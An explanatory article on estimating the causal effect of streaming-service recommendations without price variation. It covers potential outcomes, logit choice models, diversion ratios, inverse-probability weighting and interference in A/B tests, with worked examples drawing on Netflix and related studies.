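# Separating the value of recommendations from viewers' own preferences on streaming platforms without price variation

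## Why do viewing records not show what the recommender caused?

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses and orders the titles or products a service shows to each user. On a subscription streaming service, it fills most of the opening page with titles it predicts the subscriber will like. If she plays one, she may have wanted it already, or she may have picked it because it was there. Usually it is some of each, and the viewing record looks the same either way. A shop could learn something about how much customers want a product by changing its price. A flat-fee streaming service can't do this because individual titles cost subscribers nothing extra.

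Much of the recent work on this problem concerns Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Netflix and two universities, estimates a model of viewing on two million American subscribers to separate viewers' tastes from the effect of recommendations. The following paragraphs describe the problem the team faced and the two tools needed for any such separation.

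### The homepage and the other ways to a play

Netflix expects revenue of about $51.1 billion in 2026, with only about $2.7 billion from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). An extra evening of viewing therefore brings in very little money directly, but it matters because people who watch more tend to keep their subscriptions.

American subscribers had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from in October 2025, far more than anyone looks through. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked over 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. The homepage then had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each, and the same genre row could show two members completely different films. Today one large "billboard" title runs across the screen, with themed rows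 around it. Zielnicki and colleagues report that most users who pick from the recommendations do so in the top-left block of five rows by five titles, and that a ten-by-ten block covers the vast majority of such plays.

Not every play starts from a recommendation. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the first play of each session by whether it came from a recommendation, a manual search, continuing something already started, or a title the user had saved. The "continue watching" row is also on the homepage, but Zielnicki and colleagues do not count it as a recommendation. That seems sensible, though it makes the labels a little imprecise. If a recommendation gets someone to start a series on Monday, the episodes she watches for the rest of the week count as continuation.

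Netflix researchers often credit the recommender with 80% of viewing, and Aridor and colleagues apply that share to the nearly 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of 2026. Their source for the percentage is Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote in 2015 that the recommender "influences choice" for about 80% of hours and that search supplies the other 20%. The share is eleven years old, but even a current one would show only how viewers reached a title, not what they would have watched without the recommender.

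The public figures contain even less information. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists each title's views, calculated as total hours watched divided by running time. The film *War Machine* had 147 million. When *Bridgerton* returned for a fourth season, viewing of every earlier season nearly tripled compared with the previous half-year. The figures don't show whether fans went back to the old seasons on their own or because the homepage showed them those seasons.

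### Why targeting mixes taste with exposure

Netflix's internal logs are much richer, since they include what appeared on each homepage. A user has *exposure* to a title when it appears among their recommendations. Comparing how often users with and without exposure played a title does not show what the recommendation caused, because the recommender selects titles for each user based on how likely they are to play them. The users with exposure would have played the title more often than the rest even without a recommendation. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor, here taste, affects both exposure and play.

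A Spotify listener who follows an artist closely and checks for new releases every week will stream a new album whether or not it appears on her home screen. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain what goes wrong when a model learns only from recommendations that users received. Such a model mixes a user's affinity for the content with the effect of the recommendation, and it favours the listeners who are easiest to predict, many of whom would have listened without a recommendation.

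Online shops have the same problem. A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon sees a winter hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. Counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, although someone buying gloves might well have searched for a hat next. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives this example and estimates that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks studied would likely have happened anyway. The figure is old and comes from a shop, so there is no reason to expect the same one for films, but it gives an idea of how much click counts can overstate a recommender's effect.

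The problem grows over time because past recommendations affect the viewing data later used to measure taste. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described such a feedback loop at Netflix, in which members watch a title a lot, so the recommender shows it to many more members, who then watch it too.

The recommender's job is mostly to predict who will play a title, and it can do this well even if its predictions are nearly useless for identifying who plays the title *because of* the recommendation. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* describes causal inference as comparing the world in which something happened with a counterfactual world in which it did not.

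### Potential outcomes

The notation for that comparison goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who proposed it in 1923 for randomised experiments, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to other kinds of data. Take one user, one title and one day. Let Y(1) be the probability that she plays the title if the recommender shows it to her, and Y(0) the probability if it does not. The effect of the recommendation on her is

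Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe this difference directly, because on any given day the title either is or isn't among her recommendations. Averages over users are easier to estimate, and two are common. The average effect, or ATE (average treatment effect), is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users, which is the expected effect of recommending the title to a random user. It is also called the exposure effect here. The effect on the targeted, or ATT (average treatment effect on the treated), is the mean over only the users to whom the recommender showed the title.

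These definitions assume that a user's response to one title does not depend on what the recommender does with the others. That assumption is doubtful on a homepage, where slots are limited and adding one title displaces another. Defining Y(1) therefore requires a rule for which title is displaced. Zielnicki and colleagues average over random titles that the added title could displace. *CanniUplift* (2026), a paper on incentives in online retail, describes the same problem when a discount for one seller draws a customer's spending away from another.

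### A worked example: fans and others

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and 20% of them are fans of a particular title. On a given day, a fan has a 10% chance of playing the title if it is not recommended to her and a 20% chance if it is. For other users, the chances are 1% and 2%. The service recommends the title to 90% of fans and 10% of other users.

| Group | Users | Chance of a play | Plays | Plays had there been no recommendation |
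|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans, exposed | 1,800 | 20% | 360 | 180 |
| Fans, not exposed | 200 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Others, exposed | 800 | 2% | 16 | 8 |
| Others, not exposed | 7,200 | 1% | 72 | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | | 468 | 280 |

An analyst working from the logs can see that 2,600 exposed users had 376 plays (14.5%) and 7,400 unexposed users had 92 (1.2%), a raw gap of 13.2 percentage points. The logs don't include the last column or the labels "fan" and "other".

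The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only the 2,600 exposed users. They made 376 plays and would have made 188 without the recommendation, so it caused the other 188. Dividing 188 by 2,600 gives an ATT of 7.2 percentage points.

The ATE is the average of the groups' gains, weighted by each group's share of all users. Fans gain 10 points and others gain 1, so the ATE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points.

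The raw gap is nearly twice the ATT, and the remaining 6.0 points reflect only taste. Without the recommendation, the exposed users would have played the title at a rate of 7.2%, against 1.2% for the unexposed. Using the raw gap to predict the effect of recommending the title to everybody would give 13.2 extra plays per hundred users, almost five times the actual effect. The service already gets most of the plays that recommending the title can add. Extending the recommendation to the other 7,400 users would add only 92 plays, raising their play rate by 1.2 points.

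With the fan labels, the analyst could compare exposed fans with unexposed fans and get the right answer, 20% against 10%. Past viewing is a partial substitute for the labels, but the problem gets worse as the recommender improves. If the recommender showed the title to every fan and nobody else, the raw gap would grow to 19 points while the ATT was only 10, and there would be no unexposed fans to use as a comparison.

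### The logit choice model

Potential outcomes define the effect of a recommendation, but they do not provide a way to calculate what a viewer would do with a page she has never seen, or which titles lose viewers when another gains them. Economists calculate these with a model of choice, most often the logit. It suits choices among options with no natural order, such as films or Imbens and Wooldridge's (2007) example of buses, trains and cars. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman 2023) derives the conditional logit from random utility as follows.

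Each day a user attaches to every title j a utility

u(j) = v(j) + ε(j).

Here v(j) is the part that an analyst can hope to predict, and ε(j) is a random term for everything else, such as mood or company. She can also take the outside option, which means watching nothing on the platform that day. The model sets its v to zero, so every title's v measures its appeal relative to not watching. She then takes whichever option has the highest utility. If the random terms are independent draws from one particular bell-like distribution with a long right tail (the type-1 extreme value distribution), the chance that she picks title j is

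Pr(j) = exp v(j) / [1 + Σ exp v(k)],

where the sum runs over all the titles and the 1 is the outside option, exp 0. Engagement, the probability that she plays anything at all, is one minus the probability of the outside option.

Without a recommendation, v(j) is the user's *intrinsic preference* for the title, given what she has watched before. A recommendation adds a *recommendation bonus*, β, to v(j). The Netflix model is a much larger version of this.

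Suppose that on a given day a fan has a 60% chance of watching nothing, a 10% chance of playing title A and a 30% chance of playing title B. Recommending A with a bonus of β = 0.81 multiplies the odds of playing it by exp 0.81, or about 2.25, so its probability rises from 10% to 20%. The other two probabilities shrink in proportion, to 53.3% for nothing and 26.7% for B. A gains 10 points, but engagement rises by only 6.7 because the other 3.3 come from B. The proportional shrinking is a crude feature of the logit for a single user, since one dating show presumably draws more viewing from another dating show than from a documentary. The shrinking becomes less strictly proportional once the model lets users differ in their tastes.

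If somebody who is not a fan plays A with probability 1%, the same bonus of 0.81 raises her probability to about 2.2%, which is very close to the made-up numbers for "others" above. The ATT can therefore far exceed the ATE even if fans are no more suggestible than other people, as long as they are more likely to play A to begin with.

In this model, the same viewing records can arise whether or not the recommender has any effect. Suppose the recommender always shows a title to fans, 20% of them play it, and, for simplicity, the only alternative is to watch nothing. An intrinsic preference of −1.39 with no bonus gives 20%, as does an intrinsic preference of −2.20 with a bonus of 0.81. The recommendation does nothing in the first case and doubles the plays in the second. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases, because the play rate depends only on the sum of the preference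 and the bonus.

### Why a platform wants both parts

The recommendation bonus matters for estimating what the recommender is worth. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that personalisation and recommendations together are worth more than $1 billion a year to Netflix because fewer subscribers cancel. Viewers' own tastes matter for deciding which titles to license or make, and when to release them.

Mixing them up leads to double counting. In the example, the team that buys films could cite all 468 plays as proof that the title was a good purchase, while the recommender team claimed the 376 plays by exposed users. Together they would claim 844 plays, although there were only 468, of which 280 would have happened without recommendations and 188 were added by them. Such errors would add up across a catalogue in which, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024*, no single title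 accounts for more than 1% of viewing. The second season of *Squid Game*, which had the most hours in that half-year, came to 0.7%.

The service would still not lose all 280 viewers by dropping the title, since some of them would have watched something else. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) gives the example of a viewer who would probably like *Emily in Paris* but cannot find it, and who might either pick another show or turn off the app. Amazon and Apple can estimate a film's value from rentals and sales at different prices, whereas Netflix charges a flat fee for its whole catalogue.

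## What do prices normally reveal, and what can stand in for them?

Prices help economists estimate demand in two ways. First, price changes move people between products for reasons unrelated to their tastes. If a shop raises the price of one coffee and changes nothing else, some buyers switch to another brand and others go without, so the shop learns what its customers treat as a substitute.

The other job is to put a money value on what people like. In a shop that rents out films one at a time, the utility in the logit model becomes

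u(j) = v(j) − αp(j) + ε(j),

where p(j) is the price of film j and α is the utility a customer loses for each dollar she pays. Dividing any other part of utility by α converts it into dollars. Suppose the shop estimates that α is 0.27. A recommendation bonus of 0.81 is then worth 0.81 / 0.27 = $3, in the sense that recommending a film changes rentals as much as cutting its price by $3. (That is not the same as making the customer $3 better off.) On Netflix every p(j) is zero, so α drops out of the formula and any value of it fits the viewing records equally well. A change in the monthly fee could help to value the subscription as a whole, but not individual titles.

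Ordinary price changes can mislead too. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, warn that a surge in demand may push a price up, and that sellers may charge more to the customers least sensitive to price. Charging those customers more creates much the same problem as recommending titles to people who already like them, because the people who face the high price were different to begin with. Setting prices at random avoids this.

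### A film service that randomised prices and positions

Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, were able to randomise both prices and recommendations. They worked with a large telecoms company that rents films to customers through their televisions, and ran the experiment for six months in more than 600,000 households.

The company added a row called "Good Deals" to its film menu. Each month the company took a new set of 45 films from its 270 recent bestsellers and showed each household 15 of them, picked and ordered at random. It also randomly assigned households to pay either the normal price or a discounted price equal to what the film cost the company. The discount averaged 25%.

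Films at the left end of the row are the easiest to notice, and the cursor starts there. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether customers care less about price in those slots. They measured this with price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%.

| Households | Elasticity in the first slot | Elasticity in later slots |
|---|---|---|
| Premium subscribers | −0.18 | −0.30 |
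| Standard subscribers | −0.66 | −0.76 |

A 10% price rise would therefore reduce sales to premium households by about 3% in the later slots, but by less than 2% in the first. The gap is smaller if the first two slots count as prominent, and it is no longer statistically significant if the first three do.

The experiment produced only 2,238 rentals. Households paying full price rented 109 films from the first slot, against an average of 69 from each of the next seven. Those with the discount rented 89 from the first slot and an average of 85 from each of the others. Position seems to have mattered mainly at full price, which fits the elasticities. However, the regression has no separate term for the slot, so a slot that sells more at every price could appear to be one where customers care less about price. The difference appeared in the first four months and then faded, perhaps because customers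 learned that the first film in the row was no better than the others.

Because their data included prices, Zhang and colleagues could also estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. They simulated different ways of ordering 1,000 random sets of 15 films. The most profitable order gave customers 8.44% less surplus on average than the order that was best for them, and 28.7% less in the worst case. The two orders can differ because the company earns more by giving prominent slots to films with suitable margins, which are not necessarily the films that benefit customers most in those slots. Still, the most profitable order left customers with as much surplus as simpler rules, such as matching films to a favourite genre or listing the bestsellers first.

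I would trust the direction of these results more than the percentages.

The area under a demand curve with a constant elasticity of −0.3 is infinite, because total spending keeps rising with price. Any finite surplus figure therefore depends on an assumption about demand at prices far above those households faced.

Netflix could repeat half of this experiment by randomly shuffling titles between slots. It could then measure how many plays a prominent position adds, but without price variation it couldn't estimate price elasticities or surplus in dollars.

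### The diversion ratio

Substitution is easier to recover without prices. Economists usually measure it with the diversion ratio, the share of one title's lost plays that goes to another given title or to the outside option. For titles A and B, it is

D(A→B) = (increase in plays of B) / (decrease in plays of A).

Competition authorities use the same ratio to judge mergers. If many of the customers who leave one merging firm's product switch to the other's, the merged company has more reason to raise prices.

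Suppose 100 people play title A one evening. If the service removed A, 50 of them would play B and the other 50 would turn off the app. The diversion ratio from A to B is therefore 50/100, or 0.5.

Now suppose the service keeps A but stops recommending it. Many of the people who would otherwise play B found A only on the homepage, and 20 of them switch to B. The other group mostly searches for A by name, so only 5 of them stop playing it. A loses 25 plays and B gains 20, so the ratio is 0.8. Everyone's second choice is the same as before, but a different mix of people has left A.

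Conlon and Mortimer prove a general version of this. Each person has the same diversion ratio between two products whether the seller changes the price, quality or availability of the first. The type of change only affects how much weight each person gets in the average, but this can change the average substantially. In a well-known set of car data, removing a model instead of raising its price slightly understates by around 30% the share of buyers who would go without a car.

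The plain logit misses this difference because it implies the same diversion ratio from A to B whether the service removes A or just stops recommending it. The ratio is one third for the fan in the earlier example, who had a 10% chance of playing A and a 30% chance of playing B. Conlon and Mortimer show that only the plain logit and linear demand imply constant diversion ratios, so an analyst who treats diversion as a fixed number is assuming one of those two models.

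The result requires the change to be random, and the change must not make A more attractive to anyone or affect B's appeal. The last condition is hard to meet on a homepage, because if B takes A's slot, it gains plays both from viewers who would have played A and from viewers who just notice B there.

### Ways to measure substitution without prices

The following table lists the main options, with a price rise for comparison.

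| Change | Whose substitution it measures | Gives a money value? |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises | Buyers who leave at the higher price | Yes |
| The product or app disappears | Everyone who would have used it | No |
| A survey asks for a second choice | Everyone who answers | No |
| Users receive payment for using an app less | Users who cut back for the money | Yes |
| The service recommends a title less | Viewers who play it only if they are shown it | No |

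In *Effects of Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2010) removed top-selling products from vending machines and tracked what customers bought instead. For measuring substitution, removing a product is like raising its price until nobody buys it.

The same approach works for free apps. Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, used software to block Instagram or YouTube on some volunteers' Android phones. According to the working-paper version, *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022), the main experiment had 374 participants, mostly from university lab pools. About a third lost access to Instagram and another third to YouTube, for one or two weeks, while the rest kept both.

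Participants without Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps than the control group did. Those without YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps but did not measurably increase their time on other entertainment apps. Both groups spent much of the lost time off their phones. In Aridor's main estimates, that share was 82% for Instagram and 93% for YouTube, although the 95% interval for Instagram runs from 26% to 94%.

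The "off the phone" category includes time spent on the same apps on other devices, because the software blocked them only on phones. People who lost YouTube on their phones watched about 9 more minutes of it a day on their computers, compared with the 49 minutes a day that users had typically spent on the phone app. The estimate is imprecise, but some of the apparent diversion to the outside option was people watching YouTube on a computer.

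Surveys are a cheaper way to learn what people would choose instead. The British competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed, because it is hard to find enough people who would leave over a small price rise. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) gives the example of asking Camry buyers which car they would have bought instead. The answers can provide diversion ratios even when price elasticities are unknown. Such surveys probably work better for cars than for an evening's viewing, because viewers may have no second choice in mind until they see what else is on the page.

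Researchers can also create a price by paying people to use a platform less. In a four-week experiment with 3,500 people, reported in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) offered some Facebook users $4 for each hour they cut from their use. Each hour on Facebook therefore cost this group $4 in lost payments. They used it for about 30 minutes a day, compared with 80 minutes in the control group.

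Those two numbers are enough to draw a rough demand curve. A straight line through them reaches zero use at about $6.40 an hour, and the area under the line gives a consumer surplus of roughly $4.25 a day. Goodman and colleagues estimate the surplus more carefully, at about $3.40 a day per user. Their estimate also assumes a straight line, and the experiment tested only one price, so we can't tell from the data whether the curve bends.

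The payments also revealed substitution. Of the time people cut from Facebook, 39% went to activities off the phone and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat. In a parallel experiment with Instagram, the off-phone share was 29%, far below Aridor's 82% but still within his interval. Paying people and blocking an app affect different users, and the samples also differed, so the two figures need not match. The team worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in an antitrust case where the company argued that it competes with a wide range of other activities, though Meta did not fund the paper.

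A streaming service could use such payments to value its whole catalogue, but it could not practically do the same for each of 7,000 titles. Offering a viewer money not to watch a particular film would also be a poor way to find out whether she had wanted to see it.

**Changing the recommendations.** A service can vary its recommendations for thousands of titles at once without taking anything away from subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues calculate diversion ratios from the salience experiment, in which Netflix randomly showed some categories of titles more often and others less. They divide the change in each title's plays by the total plays lost by the titles that Netflix showed less. The same calculation for the outside option gives the share of lost plays that left the platform.

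Because every title stays available, these ratios mostly reflect viewers whose choices depend on what the homepage shows them. Viewers who would search for a title anyway barely affect the ratios, although they would matter a great deal if Netflix dropped it.

Random changes in recommendations can also separate the recommendation bonus from intrinsic preference, but both are still measured in units of utility. Netflix can compare a bonus of 0.81 with the appeal of another title or of watching nothing. To convert the bonus into dollars, Netflix would need an estimate of α from another source.

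## What does random variation in recommendations identify?

Take one user on one day, with everything she has watched so far held fixed, and let a coin flip decide whether title A appears among her recommendations. In the logit model, her probability of playing A and her probability of watching nothing have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it. Without the recommendation,

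log [Pr(A) / Pr(nothing)] = v(A),

and with it,

log [Pr(A) / Pr(nothing)] = v(A) + β.

The first line gives v(A), her intrinsic preference for A. That preference is the same in both lines, because a coin flip can't change what she likes, so subtracting the first line from the second leaves β, the recommendation bonus.

Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of playing A and a 60% chance of watching nothing when A is not among her recommendations. When A is recommended, those chances are 3% and 59%. Her log-odds of playing A rather than watching nothing are log(1/60) = −4.09 without the recommendation and log(3/59) = −2.98 with it. Her intrinsic preference for A is therefore −4.09, and β is the difference between the two, about 1.1. The recommendation roughly triples her odds of playing A rather than watching nothing.

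Random variation also solves the earlier puzzle of the fans who were always recommended a title and played it 20% of the time. If the service stops recommending the title to a few of them, chosen at random, those fans will still play it 20% of the time when the bonus is zero, but only 10% of the time when it is 0.81.

Neither ratio contains any title other than A. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. Luce derived the logit formula from it in 1959 (Train, 2010, *Logit*). The property is useful here because adding A to the homepage usually displaces another title. If A takes an empty slot, the user's engagement rises from 40% to about 41%. If A displaces title B, which she had a 3% chance of playing because of a bonus of the same size, her chance of playing B drops to about 1% and her engagement stays at 40%. The log-odds give a β of 1.1 in both cases.

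In practice, if A and B are both dating shows, some people who would have played B will switch to A when A takes B's slot. A's odds then rise both because A is recommended and because it gains viewers from B, and the formula includes both effects in β. The estimate will be too high for any title that tends to displace its close substitutes, which could easily happen in a row of similar shows.

### Why pooling unlike users breaks the equality

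An analyst can't observe one person's 1% chance of playing a title on a given day, only whether she plays it. So the analyst has to combine data from many users, and their tastes cancel out exactly only if the users are alike.

In the earlier example, 20% of the service's users are fans. Suppose everyone has the same bonus of 0.81 and, without the recommendation, a 60% chance of watching nothing. The service now flips a fair coin for each user.

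| Users | A, not recommended | Nothing, not recommended | A, recommended | Nothing, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 10% | 60% | 20% | 53.3% |
| Others | 1% | 60% | 2.2% | 59.3% |
| All | 2.8% | 60% | 5.8% | 58.1% |

The bottom row gives a β of 0.76, although every user has a bonus of 0.81. This gap arises even when the coin works properly, because log-odds are a curved function of probabilities, so the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds.

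Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an invented trial in which the odds ratio between treated and untreated patients is 9 in each of two groups but 5.4 when the groups are combined. Reweighting the groups cannot fix this. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) shows that if the ratio is 3 for both men and women, every weighted average of the two is also 3, but the combined ratio is different. The combined ratio is closer to no effect, and *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that it generally depends on the whole spread of patients' characteristics. Two streaming services with identical bonuses could therefore get different pooled estimates just because one has more devoted fans.

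For most titles the error is probably small, because few people are very likely to play any given title on any given day. It matters more for hits. An analyst can reduce it by predicting each user's taste from past viewing and comparing users with similar predicted tastes within the model. Another option is to estimate the average effect in percentage points instead of β, since the average effect does not have this problem.

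### Weighting by the probability of exposure

A recommender that explores rarely uses a fair coin. It might show a title to likely fans 90% of the time and to others 10% of the time. If the log records that probability, e, for each user, the analyst can estimate the average effect (ATE) without a choice model:

ATE = (1/n) Σ [ T·Y/e − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − e) ].

Here n is the number of users, T is 1 if a user was exposed to the title, Y is 1 if she played it, and both are 0 otherwise. Under inverse-probability weighting, a user who saw the title despite having only a 10% chance of seeing it stands in for ten similar users, so her play counts ten times.

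The worked example from the first section had these exposure rates. Suppose the service assigned exposure at random with those probabilities and logged them, but the analyst still doesn't know who the fans are.

| Logged e | Exposed? | Users | Plays | Weight | Weighted plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 1,800 | 360 | 1/0.9 | 400 |
| 10% | Yes | 800 | 16 | 1/0.1 | 160 |
| 90% | No | 200 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 200 |
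| 10% | No | 7,200 | 72 | 1/0.9 | 80 |

The weighted totals are 560 plays if everyone were exposed and 280 if no one were. The difference is 280 plays per 10,000 users, or 2.8 points, which is the true ATE, compared with a raw gap of 13.2 points. To get the effect on the targeted (ATT), the analyst leaves the exposed users' 376 plays unweighted and weights the unexposed users by e/(1 − e). That gives 20 × 9 + 72/9 = 188 plays that the exposed users would have made anyway, and an ATT of 7.2 points, which is also the true value.

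*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix collects this kind of data for a related decision, which asset to present to each member. A randomised policy serves a small fraction of traffic, and the system logs the exact probability of each choice at the time. Before releasing a new model, Netflix uses the weighted data to estimate how it would perform.

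More randomness is not always better. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) simulates evaluating a policy that picks only from the ten most rewarding actions, using data from a policy that picks every action equally often. In small samples, many estimates are close to zero or one. A service with 7,000 titles would have the same difficulty, because a uniformly random homepage would fill nearly all its slots with titles that the real recommender would never choose for the viewer.

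Some recommenders explore without calculating the probability of showing each title. In Thompson sampling, the system keeps a range of plausible values for each title's appeal, draws one value per title and shows the title with the highest draw. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) derives exact formulas for the probability that each option has the highest draw. If two titles have estimated play rates of 5% and 4%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the first is shown about 76% of the time, so the analyst can use 0.76 as its e. Jeunen tested the formulas on simulated data in which the system chose one item at a time rather than filling a page.

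Knowing the probability of each recommendation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Spotify withholds some recommendations at random, so Vlontzos and colleagues could observe what listeners do without them. But the company counted a stream after a recommendation only if it came within minutes or hours, and allowed two days when the recommendation was withheld. Subtracting one rate from the other would tend to understate the effect, because listeners in the second group had much longer to find the music. Spotify's servers also recorded the withheld recommendations, while phones recorded the ones shown. The number of recommendations the servers sent differed by about 30% from the number that appeared on screens, so the two groups of listeners were not quite comparable.

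### Titles that some users always or never see

The formula divides by e and by 1 − e, so every user needs some chance of seeing the title and some chance of not seeing it. Statisticians call this condition overlap. If it fails, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose the recommender shows the title to every fan and to 10% of the others. There are then no unexposed fans, so the weighted total for "nobody sees it" omits the 200 plays that fans would have made without the recommendation. The estimate is 4.8 points instead of 2.8. Now suppose the recommender shows the title to 90% of fans and to nobody else. The total for "everybody sees it" then omits the 160 plays that the others would have made if they had seen it, and the estimate is only 1.2 points.

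The bias generally depends on how much the question relies on cases that never occur in the log (*DOLCE*, 2025). Recommenders that don't explore at all are the worst case. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing methods are severely biased when the system always produces the same ranking in the same circumstances.

Probabilities close to zero cause a different problem, because a few users can dominate the result. If a user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shown a title and played it, her play counts as 1,000 plays. Analysts often drop users whose probabilities are very low or very high. The estimate then applies only to the users in between, and leaves out the keenest fans and the people least interested.

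An analyst using the logit model can assume that β is the same for everybody, estimate it from undecided users, and apply it to fans who always see the title. The assumption may be reasonable, but data with no unexposed fans can't confirm it.

### When one user's recommendations affect another's

All of these methods also assume that what the service shows one user has no effect on what another user plays. Recommenders violate this assumption because they train on everyone's data. If half the users see title A more often and play it, the recommender may predict more plays for A after its next update and start showing it to the other half too.

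*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this on a recommender with millions of users. The platform boosted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in others. In the unchanged countries, engagement with new content rose more where viewing overlapped more with the treated countries. This is a before-and-after correlation, which the team does not consider fully rigorous, but shared training data would produce the same pattern.

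Such spillovers usually make the two groups look more alike, so the estimated effect is too small. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a likely bias in this direction in its field experiment on a video platform, where only 10% of users received the treatment. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that separating the training data may not be enough. Both algorithms may still use the same behavioural features, such as a title's recent play count.

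When a company compares whole algorithms, the bias can change which one wins. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse a "greedy" algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can settle on a mediocre title and never discover a better one. In a test alongside an algorithm that explores, it learns from the other's experiments without having to explore itself, and so looks better than the exploring algorithm. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the right one on average.

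Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall performance as the company moves more users to the test's apparent winner. If performance falls, the test result is probably wrong.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data gives both less data, which may harm one more than the other. Switching all users back and forth between algorithms avoids simultaneous groups, but a recommendation made by one algorithm on Monday can lead to a play on Tuesday, when the other is running. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead weights the training data, using a model that predicts how likely it is that each data point came from each group.

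Shared training most distorts comparisons between groups that don't account for what each user saw. It should distort an estimate of β for a single title less, because it mostly works by changing what users see, and a log of each exposure and its probability at the time captures that change.

### Randomising users, titles, slots or pages

A service can introduce chance at several points, and displacement affects the answer differently each time.

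| What chance decides | What the comparison measures | What displacement does |
|---|---|---|
| Which recommender a user gets | The total effect of one recommender against another | The result includes it |
| Whether one user sees one title | The effect of that title against whatever would replace it | The title's extra plays exceed the gain in engagement |
| Which titles get a boost | The gap between boosted titles and the rest | The comparison counts it twice |
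| Which slot a title gets | The effect of a better position | Another title moves to a worse one |
| Which whole page a user sees | The total effect of one page against another | The result includes it |

Netflix regularly keeps a small fraction of members on an older recommender to measure the combined effect of its updates, as Aridor and colleagues describe. Both groups see full pages, so the comparison already includes the effect of one title displacing another. The test cleanly measures the effect on engagement, except that the two recommenders share training data. But it changes thousands of recommendations at once, so identifying the bonus for any one of them requires a model.

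Randomising title by title, as an experiment on the film-recommendation site MovieLens did, comes closer to β. Flipping a separate coin for each user and title is safer than boosting some titles for everybody. Suppose two equally popular films share one slot, each appearing half the time and getting 20 plays. If the service boosts one so that it always gets the slot, the films might get 30 plays and 10. Comparing the two suggests that boosting adds 20 plays, but boosting both would leave each with the same 20 plays as before.

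*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem on Weixin Channels, a short-video platform. The platform randomly assigned half the creators to a new promotion algorithm, but their videos received 56% of the exposures. The new algorithm also showed videos to different kinds of viewers, so part of the gap in outcomes was due to differences in audience.

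To get a reliable benchmark, the team split both viewers and creators into three separate worlds. One ran the ordinary experiment, another used only the new algorithm and the third used only the old one. For one outcome, the ordinary comparison showed a significant benefit but the benchmark showed significant harm, so relying on the ordinary comparison would have led the platform to adopt a worse algorithm. The team could correct the error by using a logit to model how videos compete for exposure, much like the logit used here for viewers' choice of titles.

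Even a perfect experiment has to combine the titles into one list per viewer. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) identifies this as the main design difficulty.

Shuffling titles that are already on the page measures the value of position. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) defines this as the change in a user's response when an item moves from one position to another and everything else stays the same. On a real page, moving one title means moving another. If A swaps places with B, the extra plays of A include any by viewers who would have chosen B in the better slot. Shuffling also doesn't measure the effect of removing A, because A is still somewhere on every user's page.

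Randomising entire pages avoids most of these complications, because the comparison covers everything the viewer sees. But there are about 10^71 ways to pick 25 titles from a catalogue of 7,000, ignoring order, so almost no page will occur twice and the probability of any particular page is minuscule. Zhan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in simulations, where the variance of probability-weighted estimates grew exponentially with the number of competing items. Analysts therefore need an assumption about how the effects of separate titles combine, such as the logit.

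### Known randomness and leftover variation

Many services don't log exposure probabilities, which take a lot of computation for a large catalogue. An analyst can still compare users who have the same viewing history but differ in whether they were shown title A, assuming that the difference is due to chance. Zielnicki and colleagues rely on this assumption, called conditional exogeneity, for their main Netflix estimates, and attribute the remaining variation in recommendations to exploration.

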